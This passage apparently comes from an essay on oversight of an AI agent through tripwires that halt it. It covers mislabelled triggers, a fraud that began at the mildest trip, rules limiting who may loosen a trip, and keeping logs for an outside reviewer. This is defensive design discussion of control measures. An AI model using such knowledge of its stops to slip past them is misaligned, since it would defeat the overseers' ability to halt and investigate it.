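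Some of those advance judgements will be wrong. A mislabelled folder could set off the data-access trip and keep a sound agent off all weekend. The fraud, by contrast, began with the mildest trip in the table. One remedy is to let anyone move a trip to a stricter class but only the security officer move it to a milder one.

Even a single-use stop can leave time to find out what happened, if the company waits until Monday to delete anything. If an update turns out to have moved the log files, the outside reviewer can approve a replacement whose only change is the corrected file location.
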